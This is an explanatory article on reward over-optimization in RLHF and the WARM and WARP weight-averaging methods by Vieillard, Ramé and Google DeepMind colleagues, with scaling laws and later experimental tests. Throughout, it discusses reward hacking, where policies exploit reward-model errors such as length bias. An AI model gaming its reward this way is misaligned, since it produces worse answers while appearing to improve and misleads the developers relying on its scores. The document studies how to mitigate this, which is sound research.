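# Nino Vieillard and the Google DeepMind Paris work on model merging and reward over-optimization

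## Reward over-optimization and the researchers who worked on it

Nino Vieillard is a researcher at Google DeepMind who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In 2024 he and his colleagues published three methods for training language models: WARM, which averages several reward models (models trained to score answers) into one, WARP, which merges several trained language models, and BOND, which trains a model to imitate the best of many sampled answers. All three relate to the problem of reward over-optimization. When developers train a language model to score well with a reward model, the score keeps rising after the answers have begun to get worse, because the language model has started to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

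### Training on preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. This model can be treated as a policy that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shifts those probabilities toward answers that people prefer.

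To do that it needs a number to maximize. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit the reward model to these choices. It is usually a language model with an extra output that gives an answer a single score, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. Under it, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

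P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice. The loss is about 0.05 for a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by three points, and about 3.05 for a pair it ranks wrongly by three points. Because the loss depends only on score differences, the scores have no natural zero, and anyone comparing two reward models has to recenter their scores first.

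The last step trains the policy to score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_anchor)

The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_anchor(y|x) over prompts x and the policy's own answers y. The anchor is often the SFT model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy produces more answers that the anchor would rarely give. Developers include the penalty because a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

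*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the exact solution of this problem. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the anchor by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, a one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so nearly all the probability goes to whatever the reward model scores highest, whether or not the score is deserved.

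### Best-of-N sampling

A developer can also use a reward model without any further training. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the SFT model, scores them all and returns the highest. This still amounts to a new policy at some distance from the old one, and there is a short derivation of how far. Replace each answer by its percentile u when all the model's possible answers stand in order of reward. A single draw lands anywhere between 0 and 1 with density 1. The best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log N + (N − 1)·E[log u], and for the best of N draws the average of log u is −1/N. Hence

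KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 4 this gives 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For N = 1,000 it gives only 5.9 nats.

Researchers long quoted the formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, because the derivation leaves out the chance of drawing the same answer twice. If a model is equally likely to give one good answer or one bad one, best-of-4 returns the good one 15 times in 16, at a true divergence of 0.46 nats. The divergence in this example can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close for long free-form text, where any particular answer is very improbable, as long as N is not too large.

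### The scaling laws of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Measuring over-optimization requires the true quality of a policy's answers at many stages of training, and collecting that many human labels is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model instead of human labelers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an OpenAI paper that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. The model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions. The researchers treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

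They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, separately with best-of-N and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm), and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards. They used no explicit KL penalty except in one set of runs. The gold reward rose and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

The paper prints sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 returned "A sponge" and best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 for the sponge to 0.90 for the tornado, while the gold model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. But results on single questions are noisy. With 30,000 samples, the winner was an answer about potholes, and the gold model, which is itself only a reward model, gave it 0.55, more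 than it had given the sponge.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward follows two simple curves. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's reward to zero. Then

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight in the RLHF objective. Roughly, α sets how fast true quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

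The reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum score, but under the stated formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the reward is β·exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting point, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

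The researchers chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment out to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. This was a fairly demanding test, and the formula predicted the longer run well.

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimize. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. By the peak formula, a smaller β with α fixed moves the peak outward exponentially, and also raises it whenever it lies beyond d = 1.

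More preference data also helped. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped a good deal. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how α and β depend on data. They tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

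Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward. KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing optimization methods, even though it gives clean trends within each one. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached the higher peak.

If the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise, so the true reward is lower than the proxy score suggests. It still rises with the proxy if the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues interpret the α term as reflecting this kind of loss. They expect actual declines in the true reward to come mainly from answers that lie outside the reward model's training data, and they attribute most of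 β to such failures. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, the proxy may have learned that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops being useful.

Their most awkward finding for RLHF practice was that a heavier KL penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL divergence but brought no measurable improvement in gold reward. They varied the penalty's weight in one set of runs, with policy and proxy both at 1.2 billion parameters. The penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence, much as stopping the run early would. This suggests that the penalty only changes where the policy ends up on the curve of gold reward against KL divergence, so any method that claims to do more than early stopping has to show higher gold reward at the same divergence. The researchers warned that the result could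 be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

### Later tests of the laws

Later work supports that warning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) repeated the test with newer models: an 8-billion-parameter policy, a 14-billion-parameter training judge, and gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. Four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 all led to reward hacking similar to that of a run with no penalty. But those experiments kept the anchor fixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a fixed anchor with one periodically reset to the current policy. With a fixed anchor, gradually loosening the penalty worked better than keeping it constant, and resetting the anchor worked better still. So the early-stopping result seems sound for a penalty toward one fixed starting model,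 but it does not apply to every use of KL regularization.

Gao and colleagues also derived, but did not test, a formula for what should happen when developers collect fresh preferences and retrain the reward model between rounds. If the coefficients stay constant and distances add up across rounds, k rounds raise the final gold reward by β·d·log k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran such rounds against a gold model. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and improvements began to level off after about three rounds. This leveling off agrees at least roughly with the formula, in which each further round adds less reward. Starting each round again from the base policy was the most robust choice, though it reduced flexibility.

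In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supplied the missing law for preference data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They treat answers as independent draws from a normal distribution and prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. This accounts for the initial square-root rise in the 2022 curves. It also implies that K should grow only with log M, because a tighter limit wastes data and a looser one risks over-optimization. Even squaring the number of comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%.

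Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57% for a straight line. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and only results from the two larger proxies, trained on noise-free labels, distinguished the two forms statistically. The researchers tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the ideal KL-penalized policy, but they did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, so the data law is still untested in the setting that matters most for RLHF.

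The original paper may overstate the true distance at the far end of its best-of-N axis. The guarantee that Beirami and colleagues give for the best-of-N formula requires N² times the probability of the likeliest answer to be small. At N = 60,000, that probability must be well below one in several billion, which is easily true of a long paragraph but may not be true of a short answer like "A sponge". The paper's claim that policy size hardly matters also has thin support, because it rests on only two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points this out and cites a contrary result from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024). With methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, a model of 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one of 1 billion.

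The newer gold-model experiments still have a weakness acknowledged in the 2022 paper. A gold model can reveal the gap between a proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. A policy that exploits errors shared by the proxy and the gold model will therefore look like a success.

### The authors of WARM, WARP and BOND

Six people co-wrote all three of the 2024 papers (WARM, WARP and BOND), according to the author lists on Johan Ferret's website. They are Alexandre Ramé, Nino Vieillard, Léonard Hussenot, Robert Dadashi, Olivier Bachem and Ferret himself. WARM has seven authors, WARP ten and BOND twenty. Ramé is first author on WARM and WARP, and Pier Giuseppe Sessa is first on BOND. Vieillard is listed second on WARM, third on WARP and fifth on BOND. Their "program" here means a series of papers with shared authors and is not an official name.

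"Paris" is also a loose label for the group. Dadashi works in Google DeepMind's Paris team and, according to his homepage, has led post-training for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models, since late 2023. Hussenot also says he leads Gemma post-training, but he is based in Zürich and often in Paris. Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Pretraining, Gemma* places a Gemma team in Paris. Ferret's website lists him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind but doesn't name a city. Bachem is a director and research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to his entry in LLMpeople, an independent directory.

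Vieillard worked on reinforcement learning theory before he worked on language models. In *Leverage the Average* (2020), he, Kozuno and colleagues analyzed why KL penalties help learning algorithms. He was then affiliated with both Google's Brain team and the Université de Lorraine in Nancy. He has no known talks, interviews or posts on alignment, so his views on it are known only from papers he co-authored.

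Ramé's main contribution was his earlier work on combining networks. In 2022 he co-wrote a paper on averaging the weights of networks so that they cope better with unfamiliar data, and his 2023 doctoral thesis at Sorbonne Université, listed by the laboratory ISIR, was about combining deep networks efficiently. He was a student researcher at Google DeepMind when the group wrote WARM, supervised by Ferret and Vieillard. In *WARM*, his slides on the method, he says the aim was to apply findings from research on generalization, including his thesis, to the design of reward models.

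## Averaging the weights of reward models (WARM)

In January 2024, Ramé and colleagues introduced WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, and designed it around two causes of reward hacking.

One cause is distribution shift. A reward model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, but during reinforcement learning it scores answers from a policy that keeps changing. As the policy moves away from the SFT model, its answers become less like those in the training pairs, and the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs becomes a poor predictor of its accuracy on the new answers. Reward models can also give unfamiliar answers more extreme scores, which pulls the policy toward them.

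The other cause is inconsistent labels. Annotators get tired, misunderstand the task or fall back on simple cues such as length, bullet points and politeness. The annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. A reward model trained on such data can learn these cues or memorize individual wrong labels.

Prediction ensembling, in which developers train several reward models and average their scores, was already a common remedy. But every model must be held in memory and score every answer, so running six models takes about six times as much memory and compute as running one. WARM is an attempt to get the same benefit from a single model.

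### The procedure

WARM starts from one pre-trained language model that has also gone through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers add an output layer that produces the score and first train only this layer, because a random output layer would distort the network's existing features once full training began. Every reward model starts with the same output layer.

They then fine-tune M copies on the same preference pairs. The runs differ slightly, because averaging identical copies would achieve nothing. Each run uses its own ordering of the pairs, a learning rate of 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001, and a dropout rate (the share of units that training randomly switches off) of 5% or 10%. The runs can also start from different points in the supervised fine-tuning, after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps. The researchers call this last variation Baklava, after the diamond-shaped pastry, because the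 paths fan out from one pre-trained model and meet again in the average.

Finally, they average the M sets of weights, number by number:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

The averaged model is the same size as one reward model and takes the same compute to run. Training still requires M fine-tuning runs, although these can proceed in parallel on separate machines. The researchers also tried averaging checkpoints from a single run, which would need less compute, but it improved accuracy less. They concluded that early checkpoints were too inaccurate and late ones were too similar.

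For the main experiments, they trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on a test set and averaged the weights of the best M. The test set contained 92,000 pairs of summaries by a range of language models, some already trained with RLHF, so it resembled what the reward models would later score. The individual reward models used for comparison were the top two from the same ranking, so they also benefited from the selection. A developer without such labeled data would have to choose models some other way.

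### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging the weights of two unrelated neural networks usually produces a network that doesn't work. For example, a tiny network can output its input unchanged using two hidden units that each output zero when their weighted input is negative. Unit A handles positive inputs, and its input and output weights are both 1. Unit B handles negative inputs, and both its weights are −1. A second network with the two units in the opposite order computes the same function. But if the two networks are averaged, every weight is zero, so the resulting network outputs zero for any input.

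Models that share their pre-training mostly escape this problem, because fine-tuning moves their weights only a short way and keeps them in the same region of low error. Researchers call the resulting property linear mode connectivity. For two fine-tuned reward models φ₁ and φ₂, and any λ between 0 and 1, it requires that

Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)·Acc(φ₁) + λ·Acc(φ₂)

Here Acc is the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. For two models that are each 76% accurate, the condition requires every mixture of their weights to be at least 76% accurate too. Researchers have observed this regularity, but no theorem guarantees it. It fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights.

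Ramé and colleagues checked the property on pairs of summarization reward models. Mixtures were more accurate than the individual models, especially when the two runs differed more. The gains were small, with all the accuracies in the four pairs they plot between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Averaging the models' scores gave almost the same curves as averaging their weights, as expected when two sets of weights are close, because the network's output then changes almost linearly between them.

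### Why averaging might resist label noise

That evidence shows only that weight averaging can substitute for an ensemble while taking less compute. Ramé and colleagues argue that it is also better than an ensemble at ignoring wrong labels, and they support this claim with a simplified model adapted from earlier work by Lin and colleagues.

In the model, each input has a label y of 1 or −1 and contains several features. Feature j is a vector z_j, which appears in the input as y·z_j plus a little noise. A training run learns the feature with probability p_j (f_j = 1) and otherwise misses it (f_j = 0). The network's first layer lets the feature through only if f_j = 1, and the output layer gives it weight only if f_j = 1, so the feature adds f_j · f_j · y|z_j|² to the score.

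Prediction ensembling multiplies the two factors within each model and averages afterwards. Since f_j is either 0 or 1, its square equals f_j, and the average over many runs is p_j. Weight averaging does things in the other order. It averages the first layers, which gives p_j, and the output layers, which also gives p_j, and only then multiplies. As the number of runs grows, the scores approach

prediction ensembling: y · Σ p_j |z_j|²

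weight averaging: y · Σ p_j² |z_j|²

Suppose 90% of runs learn one feature and 20% learn another of the same size, perhaps a quirk that helps to fit some mislabeled pairs. Ensembling scales the features by 0.9 and 0.2, a ratio of 4.5, while weight averaging scales them by the squares of these fractions, 0.81 and 0.04, a ratio of about 20. With two models, a feature that only one has learned counts for half under ensembling and a quarter under weight averaging. Ramé and colleagues suggest that in a network with L layers the exponent would be L instead of 2.

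But weight averaging doesn't weaken a bias that every run learns, because p = 1 and 1² = 1. If all the runs learn that longer summaries are better, the averaged model keeps the full length bias. The bias grows slightly relative to the useful feature that 90% of runs learn, with the ratio rising from 1.11 to 1.23.

The derivation assumes a two-layer network, infinitely many runs, unlimited training data, orthogonal features, small noise, and an output layer that fits the chosen features optimally. It also assumes that each run learns a feature completely or not at all. Real reward models don't meet these conditions. And the derivation shows only that weight averaging favors features that many runs learn, which may be unrelated to quality.

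To test the idea, the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels. Weight averaging reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than ensembling, so it had memorized less. It was slightly worse on the correctly labeled training pairs, about equal or better on new pairs of the same kind, and better on the out-of-distribution test set. The pattern fits the theory, but the advantage on the test set was again small, less than a percentage point in their main example.

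### The summarization experiments

The main experiments used TL;DR, a standard summarization dataset of Reddit posts. The reward models were PaLM-XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM language model. A much larger version, PaLM-L, supplied the preference labels by reasoning step by step about two summaries and choosing the better one. Earlier research found that such labels agree with human raters about as well as human raters agree with each other. In one condition, the researchers again flipped 25% of the labels.

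They measured the quality of the resulting summaries in two ways. PaLM-L compared the summaries in pairs, and a separate PaLM-XS model, which the policy never trains against, scored them to provide a control reward. The control model was larger than the reward models, was pre-trained separately and ranked 80.1% of the out-of-distribution pairs correctly.

In best-of-N sampling, the researchers drew up to 8 summaries per post from a PaLM policy and up to 1,000 from T5, an older Google model. WARM earned a higher control reward than either of the two best single reward models or an ensemble of the two, whether the labels were clean or flipped. The summaries it chose won up to 92.5% of comparisons with a random choice from the SFT model. Every other reward model also beat this weak baseline, but no other method won more than half of its direct comparisons with WARM with six models. In the T5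 runs, the single reward model ranked second for accuracy did better than the one ranked first, which shows how hard it is to pick a good one.

For reinforcement learning, they trained a PaLM-XS policy with a KL penalty and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. With a single reward model, the control reward rose and then collapsed. With WARM, it rose higher and collapsed later. After 3,500 steps, the policy trained on six averaged reward models beat the SFT model in 99.8% of comparisons and beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model in 79.4%. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. The researchers suspect this was because the four extra models were the least accurate.

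WARM also gave a higher control reward at the same KL divergence, which early stopping alone cannot do. The best penalty weight was lower for WARM than for a single reward model because the policy could move further from the SFT model before its answers got worse.

The researchers tested ensembles of only two models because of the computation required, so the result for six averaged models can't be compared with an ensemble of the same size. When each method used two models, WARM outperformed the ensemble.

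A more serious weakness is that PaLM-L both labeled the training pairs and judged the final summaries. If PaLM-L favors long summaries, the reward models will learn that preference, the policy will write longer summaries to exploit it, and PaLM-L will rate them as better. The control reward is a partial check, but no people rated the summaries. The researchers also tried the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with the control model supplying the labels. WARM did best there too, but they ran that test only with best-of-N, not with reinforcement learning, where hacking was much worse.

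### Disagreement and shared blind spots

The members of a prediction ensemble can disagree, an advantage that WARM gives up. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used disagreement as a warning sign. They trained five reward models from the same pre-trained model, with labels from a larger gold model, and compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimization), and the mean minus λ times the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization).

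Suppose four of the five models give an answer a score of 1, and the fifth, which has a flaw, gives it 6. All five give a second answer 1.5. The mean ranks the first answer higher, 2 to 1.5. Worst-case optimization ranks the second higher, 1.5 to 1, as does uncertainty-weighted optimization with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in best-of-N, by 1.5 to 0.

When Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, best-of-N still over-optimized with the mean but not with either of the two cautious rules. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced performance.

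WARM produces only one score, so it cannot use disagreement in this way. Ramé and colleagues did not compare it with the cautious rules, but they argue that simple averaging often does about as well as rules that account for uncertainty, citing *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a study from Google DeepMind and Google Research.

That study's main finding is less favorable to WARM. Eisenstein and colleagues pre-trained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several answers and the others to score its picks. Reward models that did not share its pre-training gave the picks much lower scores than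 those that did, and the gap did not disappear in larger models. Reward models with the same pre-training therefore seem to make many of the same errors.

Ensembles of five reward models with different pre-trainings generalized better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, although both beat single reward models. WARM cannot combine models with different pre-trainings, because linear mode connectivity depends on shared pre-training. Baklava doesn't remove this limit, since all its starting points come from one pre-trained model. In WARM's theory, an error from pre-training is likely to appear in every run, so p is close to 1 and averaging does not remove the error.

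Eisenstein and colleagues found that even varied pre-training left errors that all their reward models shared. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers.

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles can benefit from different architectures and pre-trainings, and that WARM will probably copy a length bias if every reward model has one. They argue for WARM on the grounds that larger reward models tend to be better and running several of them at once quickly becomes impractical. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes another way to reduce computation, a reward model with three output heads on one shared network. It reached about the same gold reward as a full ensemble of three, and its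 heads can still give different scores.

### Later tests

Later researchers have used WARM as a baseline for their own methods. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) averaged five reward models and used the result to train Gemma2-2B with PPO. DeepSeek-V3, which had not labeled any of the training data, compared the answers with the SFT model's, with a correction for length. Plain PPO collapsed and won 0.1% of comparisons, while WARM won 60.7%. So WARM can also work when the judge and the labeler are different.

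But two ways of rescaling the score of one ordinary reward model did better still. Rescaling by the lowest and highest scores seen so far had a win rate of 67.0%. Fu and colleagues' own method, PAR, had a win rate of 70.8%. It replaces the score with the Bradley-Terry probability that the answer beats a reference answer from the SFT model. Both methods limit how much a policy can gain by pushing a score ever higher, and neither requires training extra reward models. The researchers note that developers could combine PAR with improved reward models.

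*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also provides some indirect evidence on how WARM compares with the cautious ensembles. It introduces EPPO, a version of PPO that penalizes changes in the policy's final layer that tend to accompany reward hacking. The paper compares EPPO with several rivals, including WARM, on Llama3-8B, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The table shows how often EPPO won, so a lower number means a stronger rival.

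| EPPO's rival | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 76% | 78% | 68% | 66% |
| Ensemble, mean | 64% | 66% | 57% | 52% |
| Ensemble, worst-case | 48% | 63% | 45% | 56% |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 59% | 64% | 49% | 40% |
| WARM | 56% | 57% | 53% | 43% |

By this measure, WARM did better than the mean on all four test sets and better than each of the cautious rules on two. That is a good result for a method that runs only one reward model. However, win rates against a common rival are a rough guide, and these leave out ties.

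In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) average weights within a single reward model. They copy some of its layers into eight "experts", train these together on preference data and then merge them into one ordinary network. On TinyLlama-1.1B, versions that used four or six experts at a time generally earned a higher gold reward than WARM, though Fu and Xue give no figures for the difference. Their WARM baseline averaged only three reward models.

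Xue (2025) found in *PIRA* that WARM raised average accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points across four base models. These figures probably understate what the full method can do, because Xue averaged three checkpoints from a single run, a variant that takes less compute and that Ramé and colleagues had tried and rejected.

The clearest failure involves a shared bias. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built preference data in which the better answers also tended to contain an irrelevant bias. They tested reward models on pairs of similar answers, only one of which had the bias. An ordinary reward model scored the biased answer higher in 76.9% of pairs, and WARM did so in 96.8%. The average difference in score was nearly the same, 0.61 points for the ordinary model and 0.64 for WARM, but WARM's scores varied much less overall. Averaging had probably removed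 noise that sometimes hid the bias in a single model, so WARM favored the biased answer more consistently.

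## Merging policies and moving the anchor (WARP)

WARM makes the reward model harder to exploit. WARP, which the group published five months later, instead changes how the policy is trained against the reward model. Its first step replaces the fixed anchor in the KL penalty with one that follows the policy. Moving anchors were already common in other kinds of reinforcement learning, and in 2020 Vieillard had helped explain why they work.

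### Averaging over past estimates

In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard and colleagues studied algorithms that learn q-values. A q-value, q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. The algorithm alternates between re-estimating the q-values and improving the policy, and the improvement step carries a penalty for moving away from the previous policy:

πₖ₊₁ = the policy π that maximizes E[qₖ] − λ · KL(π ‖ πₖ)

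This has the same form as the RLHF objective, so it has the same kind of solution. The new policy is proportional to πₖ · exp(qₖ/λ). But πₖ came from the same formula one step earlier, and so on back to the start. If the first policy chose all actions with equal probability, substituting repeatedly gives

πₖ₊₁ ∝ exp((q₀ + q₁ + … + qₖ)/λ)

The sum is k + 1 times the average of all the estimates so far. Suppose an action's true value is 1 and four successive estimates are 1.6, 0.5, 1.2 and 0.7. The policy depends only on the latest estimate, 0.7, if the anchor is fixed, but on the average of all four, which is 1, if the anchor moves at every step.

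Vieillard and colleagues proved a bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. The bound depends on the size of the average error, so individual errors can cancel out, whereas earlier bounds added up their sizes. It also grows in proportion to the horizon (roughly, how many steps ahead rewards matter) rather than its square, so a horizon of 100 steps contributes a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. However, convergence is slower when the estimates contain no errors, with the remaining gap shrinking as 1/k after k iterations instead of exponentially.

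The proof assumes that the algorithm computes each new policy exactly. A neural network can only approximate it, which introduces errors that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also gives no way to make the estimation errors small or make them cancel. Vieillard and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with neural networks. The KL penalty still helped, though a NeurIPS reviewer criticized the small number of test environments.

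Averaging has a more basic limit in RLHF because it cancels errors that vary from one estimate to the next, while a reward model that overrates long answers does so every time. If developers run k rounds, each time training the policy to convergence against the same reward model and moving the anchor to the result, the final policy is proportional to π_SFT · exp(k·r/β). This multiplies the whole reward by k, including its errors. With β = 1, an undeserved lead of one point multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7 after one round and by 148 after five.

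### The three stages of WARP

*WARP*, short for weight averaged rewarded policies (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), combines three kinds of weight averaging to improve the reward-KL trade-off. A strong KL penalty toward the SFT model limits the reward, while a weak one lets the policy forget what it learned in pre-training and exploit the reward model.

The first supplies the anchor. It is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's own weights, updated after every training step:

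θ_ema ← (1 − μ) · θ_ema + μ · θ_policy

With μ = 0.01, an earlier set of weights loses 1% of its share of the anchor at each step, so its share halves in about 69 steps. After a run of 9,000 steps, almost nothing of the SFT model remains in the anchor. If the policy moves steadily, the anchor trails it by about 100 steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy can change but not how far it can eventually go. Ramé and colleagues describe this as an automatic loosening of the constraint. They also expect the averaged model to give better predictions than the policy at any single step, so that the penalty pulls the policy toward a better model.

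In the second stage, the researchers merge M policies trained separately with the same reward model, each with its own moving anchor. The runs differ only in the order of the prompts. For each policy, they compute a task vector, δ = θ − θ_init, by subtracting the starting weights from the trained weights. They found that task vectors from different runs are almost at right angles, although the full weights point in nearly the same direction because training changes them so little.

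Ordinary linear averaging shortens task vectors that point in different directions. Suppose two runs each changed the weights by a distance of 1, at right angles to each other. The linear average is ½δ₁ + ½δ₂, and by Pythagoras its length is √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71. Averaging has undone 29% of the change. Spherical linear interpolation moves along an arc between the two vectors instead of a straight line:

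θ_slerp = θ_init + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · δ₂

Here Ω is the angle between the task vectors, and λ sets how far along the arc the result lies. When Ω is 90° and λ is ½, both coefficients are sin 45°, or 0.71, and the merged vector has length √(½ + ½) = 1. The researchers apply the formula to each of the model's 28 layers separately because the angle differs between layers.

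The formula handles only two models. To merge more, Ramé and colleagues add them one at a time with λ = 1/M, a method they call "certainly" suboptimal. With three task vectors at right angles, the first two get coefficients of 0.61 and the third only 0.50, so the result depends on the order. They found this made little difference in practice.

For two vectors of equal length at right angles, the spherical merge is the linear average stretched by 41%, so any benefit of spherical merging could come from the extra length alone. The researchers tested stretched linear averages, which did about as well as spherical merges at low KL divergence but fell behind where reward was high.

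The third stage moves the merged model part of the way back toward its starting point:

θ_η = (1 − η) · θ_init + η · θ_slerp

Lowering η reduces the KL divergence proportionally more than it reduces the reward gain. If the model's outputs change roughly linearly with its weights, the KL divergence at η = 0.3 should be at most 30% of the merged model's. In the experiments, the model kept more than 30% of the merged model's reward gain. So if a merged policy gained one point of reward at a KL divergence of 100 nats, it would keep over 0.3 points at 30 nats or less. Ramé and colleagues observed the reward result in experiments and assume it in their theory.

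The model at η = 0.3 then becomes the starting point for another round of all three stages. After the last round, developers can vary η between 0 and 1, this time interpolating toward the original SFT model, and choose the point on the curve that suits them.

### The Gemma 7B experiments

Ramé and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on conversation prompts with REINFORCE. They first compared anchors. With no penalty, reward rose quickly but the KL divergence reached 200 nats within about 1,000 steps, and they stopped the run. With the SFT model as a fixed anchor and β = 0.1, reward stalled at about −0.62. Reducing β to 0.01 let it reach about −0.46 before it stalled again. The moving anchor with β = 0.1 matched the weaker fixed penalty at low KL divergence and gave a better trade-off beyond that. (The paper's account of this comparison prints μ as 0.1, at which an old weight's share would halve in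 under seven steps. The general setup has 0.01.)

Merging two policies with the spherical formula gave higher reward than either policy alone, at a slightly higher KL divergence. Linear averaging mostly lowered the KL divergence. After interpolation toward the starting point, the merged models had higher reward at a given KL divergence than the runs that produced them, and merging more policies, up to five, improved this tradeoff further. Longer training also helped at low KL divergence, as long as it was followed by interpolation with a smaller η.

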